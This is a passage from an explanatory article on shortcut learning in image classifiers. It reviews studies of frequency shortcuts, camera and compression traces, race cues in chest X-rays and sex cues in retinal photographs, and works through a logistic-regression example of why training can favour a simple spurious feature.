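The architecture was the same throughout, so the images and categories must have shaped which properties the networks used. But some of the networks behind the main results for photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial networks were trained from scratch. Burgert and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the photographs, and these relied more on colour and texture than the pretrained ones did.

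Results also varied within a single dataset. For 88% of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, classification depended more on local shape than on texture. Local shape mattered unusually little for some categories, including guacamole, stone walls, spiders' webs and zebras. The same could easily be true of a painting style, since a style has no outline.

### Zebras, window screens and spatial frequency

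Spatial frequency is how quickly light and dark alternate across a picture. A sky that fades slowly from pale to dark has a low spatial frequency, and the close hatching of an engraving has a high one. The Fourier transform breaks any picture into a uniform background and many striped patterns, each with its own frequency, direction, position and strength. Researchers can delete some of the patterns and rebuild the picture from the rest.

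Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for cues that people would not notice. They deleted one frequency at a time from images in ten ImageNet categories and recorded how much worse the network's predictions became. For each category, they then rebuilt the whole test set, including the images from the other nine categories, using only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that category.

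A small network, ResNet-18, recognised 96% of ordinary zebra photographs and still recognised 80% when only 5% of the frequencies remained. It also labelled 12% of pictures of other things "zebra" when they were reduced in the same way, compared with 0.2% of the originals. Wang and colleagues call this a frequency shortcut, because a few frequencies can be enough to produce the answer even when the picture shows something else. A random 5% of frequencies is a useful comparison, since a network may give the same answer for any badly damaged picture.

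The network also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence, mistakenly treating stripes as sufficient to identify a zebra. Its reliance on stripes is hardly an accident of the training data, though, because they distinguish a zebra from a horse.

Wang and colleagues added stylised pictures to the training data to make shape more important. The zebra shortcut nearly disappeared, but a new one, which seemed to be based on shape, appeared for Siamese cats. The network recognised 98% of the cats from their selected frequencies, but also labelled 55% of the other rebuilt pictures "Siamese cat".

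To test the consequences, the researchers collected paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions of related objects, such as horses in place of zebras and fishing vessels in place of container ships. On average, ResNet-18 matched 37% of these pictures to the related category. It matched only 3% of the horses, but 43% of the fishing vessels, whose texture resembles that of container ships. Tabby cats, which stood in for Siamese cats, beat the average in only one of the six networks, and by less than half a percentage point, although Wang and colleagues say that they also did better than average.

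The horse result can also be interpreted another way. The network has no category for horses, so the test counts "zebra" as the right answer for a horse, but labeling a horse as something other than a zebra is not obviously a mistake.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They tested random groups of frequencies instead of single ones, kept the most useful groups and repeated the search at finer and finer resolution. This method took about nine days, compared with an estimated 354 for the old one.

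Testing frequencies in groups also revealed more than the old method did. The frequencies found by the old method let the network recognise only 2% of ox pictures, while those found by the new method let it recognise 90%. On the ten original categories, the new method found six strong shortcuts and the old one found two. Several frequencies can carry the same information, so deleting any one of them may do no harm, just as a pigeon that knew two cues could have done without one of them. An experiment that removes cues one at a time can therefore miss a cue that matters.

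The most striking result in the full search was for "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary photographs but 94% of those rebuilt from the selected frequencies. Removing about 95% of the frequencies improved recognition, presumably because the rest of the picture, such as the view through the window, had made the mesh harder to detect.

Relying on these frequencies did not always make the networks less reliable. The networks generally did better on categories with shortcuts than on the others when tested on new photographs and on pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects, because these images mostly preserved texture. The advantage largely disappeared for sketches and reversed for a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions. One network relied heavily on shortcuts but still made good use of other information.

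### What happens when contrast changes

None of these studies was designed to test tonal contrast, although Burgert and colleagues changed it as a side effect of editing texture. One measure they used to check this edit was local variance, the square of the standard deviation of brightness within a small window. The bilateral filter reduced local variance to about 55% of its original value. RMS contrast is a standard deviation, so this is roughly equivalent to reducing local contrast to 74% (the square root of 0.55).

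People kept 98% of their accuracy under almost the same filter, CLIP kept 95% and the basic ResNet-50 kept 80%. So a moderate loss of fine contrast barely affects people but can affect some networks. We can't infer much about chiaroscuro from this result, though, because the filter mainly removes faint detail and leaves strong edges and large areas of shadow almost untouched. ResNet-50's accuracy may also have dropped because the filter removed texture, rather than because it reduced contrast.

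The newest results for vision-language models concern excessive contrast. In *VisMoDAl* (2025), an expert used an interactive tool to examine how a model described photographs after their contrast was increased. The model began to emphasise colour in a black-and-white picture, which it had not done before the change. It also mistook a cat's brown fur for white. The expert concluded that the edit amplified already high contrast, and that this significantly influenced the model's focus and predictions.

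These are a few examples from one case study, and the task was description, not classification. But the white cat shows why contrast is hard to change by itself. Making the light parts of a colour photograph lighter also washes out their colour. If Qwen3 changed its answer for a painting after such an edit, the cause could be the colour of a dress rather than the light falling on it.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, probably because their huge training sets contain so many damaged pictures. The study therefore focused on noise, blur and snow, which affect the models more. It measured accuracy at several points in the models, including the stage that translates visual information into a form the language model can use, and found that accuracy held up best in the final response. Changing an image can thus disturb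 a model's internal activations without changing its answer much, so a contrast experiment should measure both.

### A contrast test for the Sargent

The Sargent painting and concept 67 seem to share a light-dark contrast. The simplest way to test whether Qwen3's answer depended on that contrast is to reduce it in the image of the painting and run the model again.

If L is the luminance of a pixel and m is the mean luminance of the painting, the new luminance is

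L′ = m + k(L − m)

The number k controls the contrast. When k is 1, the painting is unchanged, and when k is 0, every pixel has the same luminance. When k is 0.25, every pixel moves three quarters of the way towards the mean. The stark patch from the opening section (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) has a mean of 0.5, so its dark pixels become 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4 and its light pixels become 0.6. This gives the soft patch (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6), and RMS contrast falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

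This edit has two advantages over blurring. It leaves every outline in place, because pixels that were lighter than their neighbours are still lighter. It also weakens all the striped patterns in the Fourier transform by the same factor, which preserves the balance between broad shapes and fine detail.

Researchers would make copies of the Sargent at, say, k = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and record the activation of concept 67 and the score for each style. If tone drives the activation and the score for Realism, both should fall steadily as k falls, and the classifier may eventually choose another style. If content drives them, both should stay roughly level as long as the figures and objects remain recognisable. The results could also be mixed.

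| Activation of concept 67 | Score for Realism | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Tone drives both, unless the edit has damaged the picture in general |
| Falls | Stays level | The concept responds to tone, but the answer depends on something else |
| Stays level | Falls | Tone affects the answer through other concepts |
| Stays level | Stays level | Content drives both, or the model remembers the painting |

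The opposite edit would make the test much stronger. An artist or an image editor could replace the people and objects in the painting while keeping the pattern of light and dark. The concept and the answer should both remain if tone drives them, and fall if content does. Replacing the figures would also alter some texture and outlines, so historians would need to check the new version before anyone ran the model on it.

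If both measures fall when the painting is softer, a further step could test whether the concept carries the effect. The Columbia team removed a concept by subtracting its direction from the model's activations. Here researchers would do the reverse and add back what the softened copy had lost:

h + (a − a′)·v

where h is the model's activations for the softened copy, v is the direction of concept 67, and a and a′ are its activations in the original and the softened copy. If this restores the score for Realism, the contrast probably affects the answer through concept 67. Adding a random direction of the same size should not restore it.

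### Controls for the contrast test

The formula applies to physical luminance, but image files store values on a different scale that is closer to perceived lightness. Researchers would have to convert the file to luminance, apply the formula and convert it back. This keeps the mean luminance constant but changes the mean of the stored values, which the model receives. On the standard lightness scale from 0 to 100, the stark patch averages about 67 and the soft patch about 76. The experiment therefore also needs copies that are lighter or darker overall but keep their original contrast, to check whether the model is responding to brightness.

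Researchers can change a pixel's luminance without changing its hue by multiplying its red, green and blue light values by the same factor, L′ / L. But this can push a value above the maximum of 1. For example, a dark red pixel with values of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 has a luminance of about 0.1. Raising its luminance to 0.4 would multiply the red value by four, to 1.2. The file would store this as 1, which would change the hue. Running the whole test on grey copies would avoid this problem, provided that Qwen3 still classifies the grey original correctly.

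Both measures might also fall because the edit damages the picture in general. Low-contrast pictures may be rare in the training data, and faint details may disappear. Asking the model to name the objects in each copy would show whether it can still recognise them. Researchers should also track concepts with no obvious link to tone, such as "human figures". If that concept weakens as much as concept 67, the edit has affected more than tone. Testing other edits that change the pixels by a similar amount, such as mild noise, would show how easily the score for Realism falls even when contrast is not the target.

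The model converts its five style scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, which could hide an effect. Subtracting concept nine, which includes chiaroscuro, lowered the model's score for Baroque, so softening the Sargent could lower the scores for both Baroque and Realism and leave Realism in first place. The researchers should therefore compare the raw scores from before the conversion.

Experiments also need to separate contrast across the whole painting from contrast within patches, because the concepts came from patches that the model saw one at a time. Suppose a tiny painting has a dark patch with luminances 0.1 and 0.3 and a light patch with 0.7 and 0.9. Using the mean of the whole painting, the formula gives 0.4, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6. Using each patch's own mean, it gives 0.175, 0.225, 0.775 and 0.825. Both versions reduce the contrast inside each patch to a quarter, but the second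 only lowers the RMS contrast of the whole painting from 0.32 to 0.30. If only the first version lowers the score for Realism, the model is using the broad division between light and dark areas. Experimenters would need to blend the edges between patches so that the model does not respond to visible seams.

Finally, one painting is not enough, especially a published Sargent that the model may recognise. A convincing test would use many Realist paintings, some with strong contrast and some soft, along with paintings in the other four styles and, if possible, works that have never appeared online. Each altered painting would be compared with its original. If the model uses strong contrast to identify Realism, raising the contrast of the soft Realist works should increase both the activation of concept 67 and the score for Realism. k would have to stay low enough that no pixel passes pure black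 or white, which means at most 1.25 for the stark patch.

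## Unexpected cues in photographs and medical images

Softening the tonal contrast in the image of the Sargent would show whether Qwen3 relies on it, but not whether the contrast came from Sargent or from whoever photographed the canvas. Researchers outside art have done more to trace unexpected cues to their sources, in models for everyday photographs, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinas. Some cues came from cameras and software, and others from the body. Researchers still dispute the source of the chest X-ray cue.

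### Traces of the camera and the file

A digital photograph carries traces of how it was made. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, sharpening raises the contrast along edges, and the lens and exposure leave subtle marks. At ordinary settings, people rarely notice these traces.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether such traces survive in visual encoders. A visual encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other software can use to classify the picture or find similar ones. The researchers processed each picture in a large collection with a randomly chosen setting, then trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the encoder's numbers. With six levels of JPEG compression, guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the probe was right more than 80% of the time with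 the best encoders. Of the 47 encoders, those trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, generally retained the most information about processing.

Camera settings needed a different test because photographers choose them to suit the subject, so a probe could guess a long lens by recognising a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data and split them so that no photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets. They also blanked out the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. Probes on every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, whereas random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

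To test whether the traces affect content recognition, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. In one arrangement, training pictures from the correct category had the same processing setting as the test picture, and all the others had a different one. Another arrangement reversed this. These arrangements changed accuracy considerably for some encoders, and JPEG compression had the largest effect.

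Researchers usually test robustness by using one setting for all the training pictures and another for the test pictures. When Ramos and colleagues did this with compression, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. The compression did little damage to the pictures, but it misled the classifier when it made a picture resemble the wrong category. A test that alters every picture in the same way would miss this effect.

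The researchers acknowledge that these arrangements are extreme, but they also ran a more natural test with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph from each pair to search for the other. Some encoders almost always found the match when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the search photograph, but their success rate could fall below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type.

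### Why the traces predict content

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. A model that learns to predict content can therefore gain a little accuracy by detecting the camera settings.

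The association between JPEG settings and image categories, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible), was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version retained more information about how images had been processed, and differences in processing disrupted their recognition of content more. This comparison is only suggestive, because both values are small and the encoders' training also differed in other ways.

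A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then compressed each training image using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. An image's compression setting gave no information about its content when p was zero, but at 100%, knowing the setting would have narrowed the 1,000 possible categories to about 45.

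The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As the correlation grew stronger, the network retained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with recognition. Strong correlations lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test images but raised it on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training set. A developer who had only the second kind of test image would have chosen the network that relied most on compression.

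The team found a similar pattern with camera settings. They made three training sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which the correlation between content and camera settings (Cramér's V) was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest correlation were consistently the most easily misled by the type of camera.

Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to these traces. It also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Random colour changes usually include changes in contrast, which make contrast less useful for predicting the category during training.

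Sensitivity to the traces can also be useful. Networks trained on images whose compression correlated strongly with their content were better at distinguishing AI-generated images from real photographs, a task in which the model is meant to detect small differences in the pixels.

Neither study used paintings, but models receive paintings as photographs. If one museum supplied many of the Realist works in a collection, a model could learn to treat that museum's lighting and file settings as signs of Realism. Giving Qwen3 two independent photographs of each painting, like the pairs from the two cameras, would test this.

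### Race in chest X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a cue that the researchers could not isolate. They trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from X-rays and scans, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one.

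The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the probability that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. It was between 0.96 and 0.98 when they tested networks on a collection from a different source.

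The researchers then tested whether patients' other characteristics could explain the result.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. But a network trained on a set with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. The researchers don't explain this result in their discussion. Balancing the diseases may have left too few images for training, or disease may matter more than the table suggests.

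Altering the images did not reveal a specific cue either. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on one collection after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. Networks also performed well after a filter had removed so much coarse structure that radiologists could not tell the picture was an X-ray. In most cases, they performed almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole image.

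These results rule out a single local cue, such as a marker in one corner, but not a cue that runs through the whole picture. Raising the contrast of an entire X-ray, for example, changes every ninth of it. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in imaging practice were responsible, because the networks worked on images from other hospitals and also when all the training images came from one type of equipment. They add that staff at two of the sources imaged all patients by the same processes, but they only assume that this was done "independently of race".

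### Grey levels and window width

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether overall tone was enough to identify race. They reduced each X-ray to the percentage of pixels at each of 255 grey levels. This removes the shapes of the heart, lungs and ribs but preserves the information needed to calculate RMS contrast.

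The study used 298,827 images. The best model using only these percentages distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77, while networks given full images reached 0.99. Overall tone therefore carried some of the information, but networks could extract much more from the full images.

The difference in grey levels could come from patients' bodies or from the imaging process. Images of Black patients had, on average, more pixels in a dark range linked mainly to background, skin and muscle, and fewer in a bright range linked to bone and some organs. But Burns and colleagues scaled each image by its brightest value, so a bright metal marker or implant could make the rest of an X-ray darker without any difference in the patient's tissue.

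They tried to control for equipment by using images from one scanner model, fixing the voltage of the X-ray tube and restricting the exposure. Neural networks using only the grey-level percentages had an AUC of 0.75 with the voltage fixed, 0.68 with the exposure restricted, and 0.40, which is worse than guessing, with both controls. These results are too erratic to show how much the equipment contributed.

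Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, varied acquisition and display settings to see whether they affected the predictions. One was window width, which determines the contrast that a viewer sees. An X-ray detector records more levels than a screen can usefully show, so display software spreads a chosen range of them between black and white. If x is the recorded value, c the centre of the window and w its width, the displayed value is

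(x − c) / w + 0.5

Values below 0 become black and values above 1 become white. Suppose two tissues have recorded values of 0.45 and 0.55, and c is 0.5.

| Window width | Displayed values | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 |

The contrast increases fivefold although nothing about the patient has changed. This is the same operation as the contrast edit proposed for the Sargent, with k = 1/w.

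Lotter found that such technical parameters influence the recognition of race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the patient's position relative to the machine as a major contributor. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often take portable X-rays from the front, which look different from standard images taken from behind. About 60% of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections Gichoya and colleagues used, are portable, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. If a hospital uses portable machines more often for one racial group, a network can predict race partly from the type of image.

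Lotter's result weakens the assumption that imaging is independent of race, but it does not show that imaging explains the whole effect. If a network had learned a real difference in how bright some tissue appears, narrowing the window would alter that brightness and could change the network's prediction, even if technicians had used the same window for everyone. To show that the window setting is the source of the effect, researchers would also need to find that the setting differed between groups and that the networks did worse once it was the same for everyone.

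*RadDiff* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, attributing race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders. It bases this on verbal descriptions of how X-rays from White and Asian patients differ, but describing a difference does not show how much the prediction depends on it.

### Encoding race and using it

A network trained to predict race learns to use any information that helps, even if a network trained to diagnose disease might ignore it. Sutariya and Petersen therefore trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, and then trained a separate classifier to predict race from the frozen network's internal activations.

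The researchers compared ordinary X-rays with versions prepared in three ways. The first evened out local contrast by spreading the grey values in each small tile over a wider range. The second cropped the picture to a box around the lungs, and the third blanked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. They trained the networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on held-out images from it and on CheXpert, a separate collection.

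| Preparation | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUC, CheXpert | Diagnostic gap between racial groups, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Area outside the lungs blanked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Evening out the contrast had almost no effect on race prediction. This is fairly weak evidence against local contrast as the main cue, because the method redistributes contrast instead of removing it. The researchers also trained a new network on the altered images, and that network could have learned to use other cues.

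Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced race prediction on CheXpert with little loss of diagnostic performance, though it made no clear difference on MIMIC-CXR. Blanking the area outside the lungs reduced race prediction the most but left the diagnostic gap between racial groups unchanged, so removing information about race from a network does not necessarily make its diagnoses more equal.

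The race AUCs of about 0.64 are also far below those of Gichoya and colleagues. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the diagnostic network seems to have retained only part of the available information about race. Sutariya and Petersen also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that X-ray diagnosis networks encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs. Training for diagnosis apparently did not make these networks rely much on race, if at all.

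*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that, across five datasets, a chest X-ray model missed disease more often in several groups, including Black patients and women. The gaps were larger than those for radiologists, and the model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could read from the images. The model may have used that information as a shortcut, but differences in the patients' ages, diseases or recorded diagnoses could also cause such gaps.

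In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks trained to distinguish Black from White participants using heart scans relied mainly on areas outside the heart. Cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced the networks' accuracy almost to chance. Models that outline the heart were less racially biased when trained on cropped images, but some bias remained. The surrounding area probably contributed to the bias but was not the only cause.

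### Skin lesions and colour balance

Dermatologists can often say whether a visible property of a skin lesion matters for diagnosis. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this expertise to audit classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), concerns distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from lesions that resemble it.

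A generative model produced counterfactual images, altered versions of a picture that show what would change a classifier's answer. For example, one version of a mole might receive a higher melanoma score than another. Dermatologists judged which differences were medically relevant and which came from conditions such as lighting or colour balance.

This method gives a clearer comparison than the patches in the Columbia study did, because the dermatologists could look at versions of the same lesion. The differences between the versions also change the classifier's score, whereas a property shared by several patches may not.

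Colour balance is a cue that experts can see but do not want a classifier to use. The same mole looks more orange under a warm lamp than in daylight unless the camera corrects for the lighting. If a classifier treats the orange tint as a sign of melanoma, replacing the lamp in an examination room could change a diagnosis.

A counterfactual image may still change several properties at once. Darkening a mole also raises its contrast with the surrounding skin, so either change could explain a higher melanoma score. The dermatologists' judgement also cannot establish whether a feature predicts melanoma. Red skin in a photograph may come from the lamp or from inflammation, and people with pale skin have a higher risk of melanoma. Photographing the same lesion under several lamps would separate the effect of lighting from that of the skin.

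Some cues come from doctors. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues on the association between surgical skin markings and a melanoma network's performance. Doctors may mark a lesion because they already consider it suspicious. The ink would then predict melanoma quite well, but only because it reflects the doctor's judgment.

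DeGrave's team suggests that similar audits could help in radiology and pathology, according to Stanford HAI. But experts would have more trouble judging the altered images when a model predicts race from X-rays, because they know of no visible sign of race in an X-ray.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Ophthalmologists do not normally try to tell a patient's sex from a fundus photograph, a colour picture of the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result.

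In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then obtained an AUC of 0.93 with 175,825 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. This is still much better than guessing, but some of what the network learned may have been specific to the UK Biobank's cameras or participants.

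The networks' predictions did not show which property they used. Korot and colleagues found that the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision, was important to their model, while another team's results pointed to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* notes that the specific features have not been identified, even with heat maps. A heat map can show that the optic disc matters without showing whether its shape, colour or contrast is responsible.

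Other researchers started from measurable properties. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group, which measured the colour around the optic disc, the disc's shape and the course of the blood vessels. Photographs of women's eyes had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model using such measurements had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

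The position of an artery is a property of the eye, and a researcher can measure it without a neural network. Colour intensity is less clearly a property of the eye, since it depends on the camera and flash as well as the tissue. But if men and women attend the same clinic and have the same kind of photograph taken, the camera is unlikely to differ systematically between them.

These measurements show that men's and women's retinas differ, but the networks may use other differences. The measured features gave an AUC of 0.78, well below the networks' 0.93 and 0.97, although the participants were also different. The extra accuracy could come from finer measurements of the same features, features that nobody has named, or quirks of the datasets.

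Delavari and colleagues (2023) connected the two approaches by turning candidate features into hypotheses and testing them. A hypothesis such as "a certain area is darker in men's eyes" can be proved wrong, unlike the resemblance that the historians suggested for the Sargent.

The test needs new images because a search through enough features will find some differences by chance. If researchers test 20 features that do not differ between the sexes, about one will still pass the usual 5% threshold. It is much less likely to pass again in a separate group of patients. A difference that passes repeatedly shows how men's and women's eyes differ, but researchers would need to experiment with edited photographs to show that the network uses it.

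### Artefacts, findings and what an audit can settle

Researchers treated compression and colour balance as artefacts because these can change while the photographed object stays the same. They treated the position of a retinal artery as a finding because it is a property of the eye and stays the same when the camera changes. The distinction depends on the source of the cue, regardless of how well the cue predicts the category. An ink mark beside a mole is therefore an artefact, even though it may predict melanoma better than many properties of the mole itself.

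Whether an unexpected cue counts as spurious depends on the model's purpose as well as where the cue came from. An ink mark is useless to a doctor who wants an independent opinion, but it could help an archivist find photographs of lesions that doctors considered suspicious.

Race prediction from X-rays remains harder to classify because researchers have not found a measurable bodily feature or an imaging difference that explains the high AUCs, which may have several causes. Any bodily difference between the groups would not necessarily be innate, since work, illness and access to healthcare also affect the body.

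An audit that only observes a model's predictions and activations cannot separate the effects of how an X-ray was taken from those of the patient's tissue when the two occur together. Suppose that 60% of one group's X-rays and 40% of another's are portable, and that portable X-rays have lower contrast. If the groups are the same size, a low-contrast X-ray is more likely to come from the first group, even if the patients' bodies are identical. Differences in the patients' tissue could change contrast by the same amount, and the grey-level percentages might look the same in both cases.

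Repeating every X-ray with different settings would help, but it would expose patients to radiation for no medical benefit. Researchers can instead change the display window of existing files, although this cannot undo differences in how staff took the images. They could also compare existing X-rays of the same person. The version of MIMIC-CXR that Gichoya and colleagues used has 228,915 images of 53,073 patients, an average of about four each, which suggests that many patients have several.

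A patient's self-reported race is usually the same across these images. If a network's race score changes whenever the patient moves from a portable machine to a standard one, the imaging affects the prediction, though illness could also explain part of the change because patients often have portable X-rays when they are sickest. A stricter comparison would use pairs taken close together in time, with the same diagnosis but different machines. If the score hardly changes across such pairs, the type of machine is unlikely to explain how the network recognises race.

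## Why training favours simple visual features

A scanner or camera can add an unexpected cue to a set of images, but the images usually still contain the property the model is supposed to use. Training can produce a classifier that relies on the added cue even when the intended property is more reliable. To study why this happens, theorists have used models small enough to analyse mathematically.

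### A formal definition of a spurious feature

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature by a condition on probabilities. Their paper is about choosing optimisation algorithms, but the definition applies to any prediction task. They split the input into a core feature and a spurious feature that meet two conditions:

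- In the training data, the spurious feature still carries information about the label when the core feature is known.
- In use, it carries no such information.

Suppose the core feature is a painting's subject and the label is "Realism". Among training pictures of farm workers, 90% of those with strong contrast are Realist, compared with 70% of those with soft contrast, so contrast helps predict the label even when the subject is known. If both figures are 80% in the museum that uses the model, contrast doesn't help there, and it meets the definition for pictures of farm workers.

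This definition is not standard. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Tanaka and colleagues' definition is also narrow. If strong contrast became a sign of other styles in the museum, the model would make serious errors, but the contrast would not count as spurious because it would still carry information.

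### A worked example

Suppose each painting has a label y, which is +1 for Realism and −1 for any other style, and a classifier receives two numbers for each painting. The first, the core feature, is 0.2y, so its sign always matches the label but its magnitude is small. The second, the tonal feature, equals y in 95% of paintings and −y in the other 5%.

Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means Realism. Training tries to minimise the average loss, where the loss for one painting is

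ln(1 + e^(−y × score))

Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When both weights are zero, the movement in each weight is proportional to half the average of y times the feature:

Core: ½ × 0.2 = 0.1

Tone: ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

With a step size of 1, these are the new weights. A Realist painting with the usual tone now scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.47, and one with the unusual tone scores 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43. The score always has the same sign as the tonal feature, so accuracy is 95% in training and 5% if the correlation reverses. Tone gets the larger weight despite its errors because its values are five times as large.

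As training continues, the loss on the typical paintings becomes small, so they have less effect on the weights. The exceptions then have relatively more effect, and they favour the core feature. With a step size of 1, the core feature outweighs tone after about 600 steps.

| Stage | Core weight | Tonal weight | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.1 | 0.45 | 95% | 5% |
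| After about 600 steps | 9.1 | 1.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum-margin solution | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows the direction that the weights approach in the long run. These data are linearly separable, which means that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up such weights always reduces the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their ratio settles. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this ratio approaches the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the categories.

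An equivalent way to find this solution is to look for the smallest weights that give y × score a value of at least 1 for every example. If a is the core weight and b the tonal weight, the conditions are

0.2a + b ≥ 1 (usual tone)

0.2a − b ≥ 1 (unusual tone)

Adding them gives 0.4a ≥ 2, so a must be at least 5. When a is 5, b must be 0, and the classifier does not use tone.

The theorem assumes logistic regression with no penalty on large weights. According to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), it holds for almost all linearly separable datasets, from any starting weights and with any bounded step size. But Soudry and colleagues also showed that convergence is extremely slow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a stage when the weights grow while their direction slowly turns. A developer who stops training early may therefore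 get the classifier in the first row.

### Noise and memorised exceptions

More training corrects the classifier here because the core feature always has the right sign. If the core feature sometimes has the wrong sign, independently of tone, the data are no longer separable and the weights converge to finite values. A feature that has the right sign with probability p then adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the score or subtracts it, depending on the feature's sign.

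| How often the core feature is right | Contribution of core feature | Contribution of tone | Feature that decides when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.9 | Core |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.9 | Tone |

In the 90% case, however long training lasts, the classifier still follows tone and its accuracy falls to 5% if the correlation reverses. Tone is the better predictor in the training data, so this is not a failure of gradient descent.

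Noise in the core feature also determines whether tone can count as spurious under the formal definition. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, tone adds no information about the label, so it does not count as spurious even when the classifier relies on it. Tone does add information in training when the core feature is right only 99% of the time, and it can then meet the definition.

A classifier will not necessarily end up using a core feature eventually, even if that feature predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear task in which the maximum-margin solution depends on the shortcut even though a perfect feature is available.

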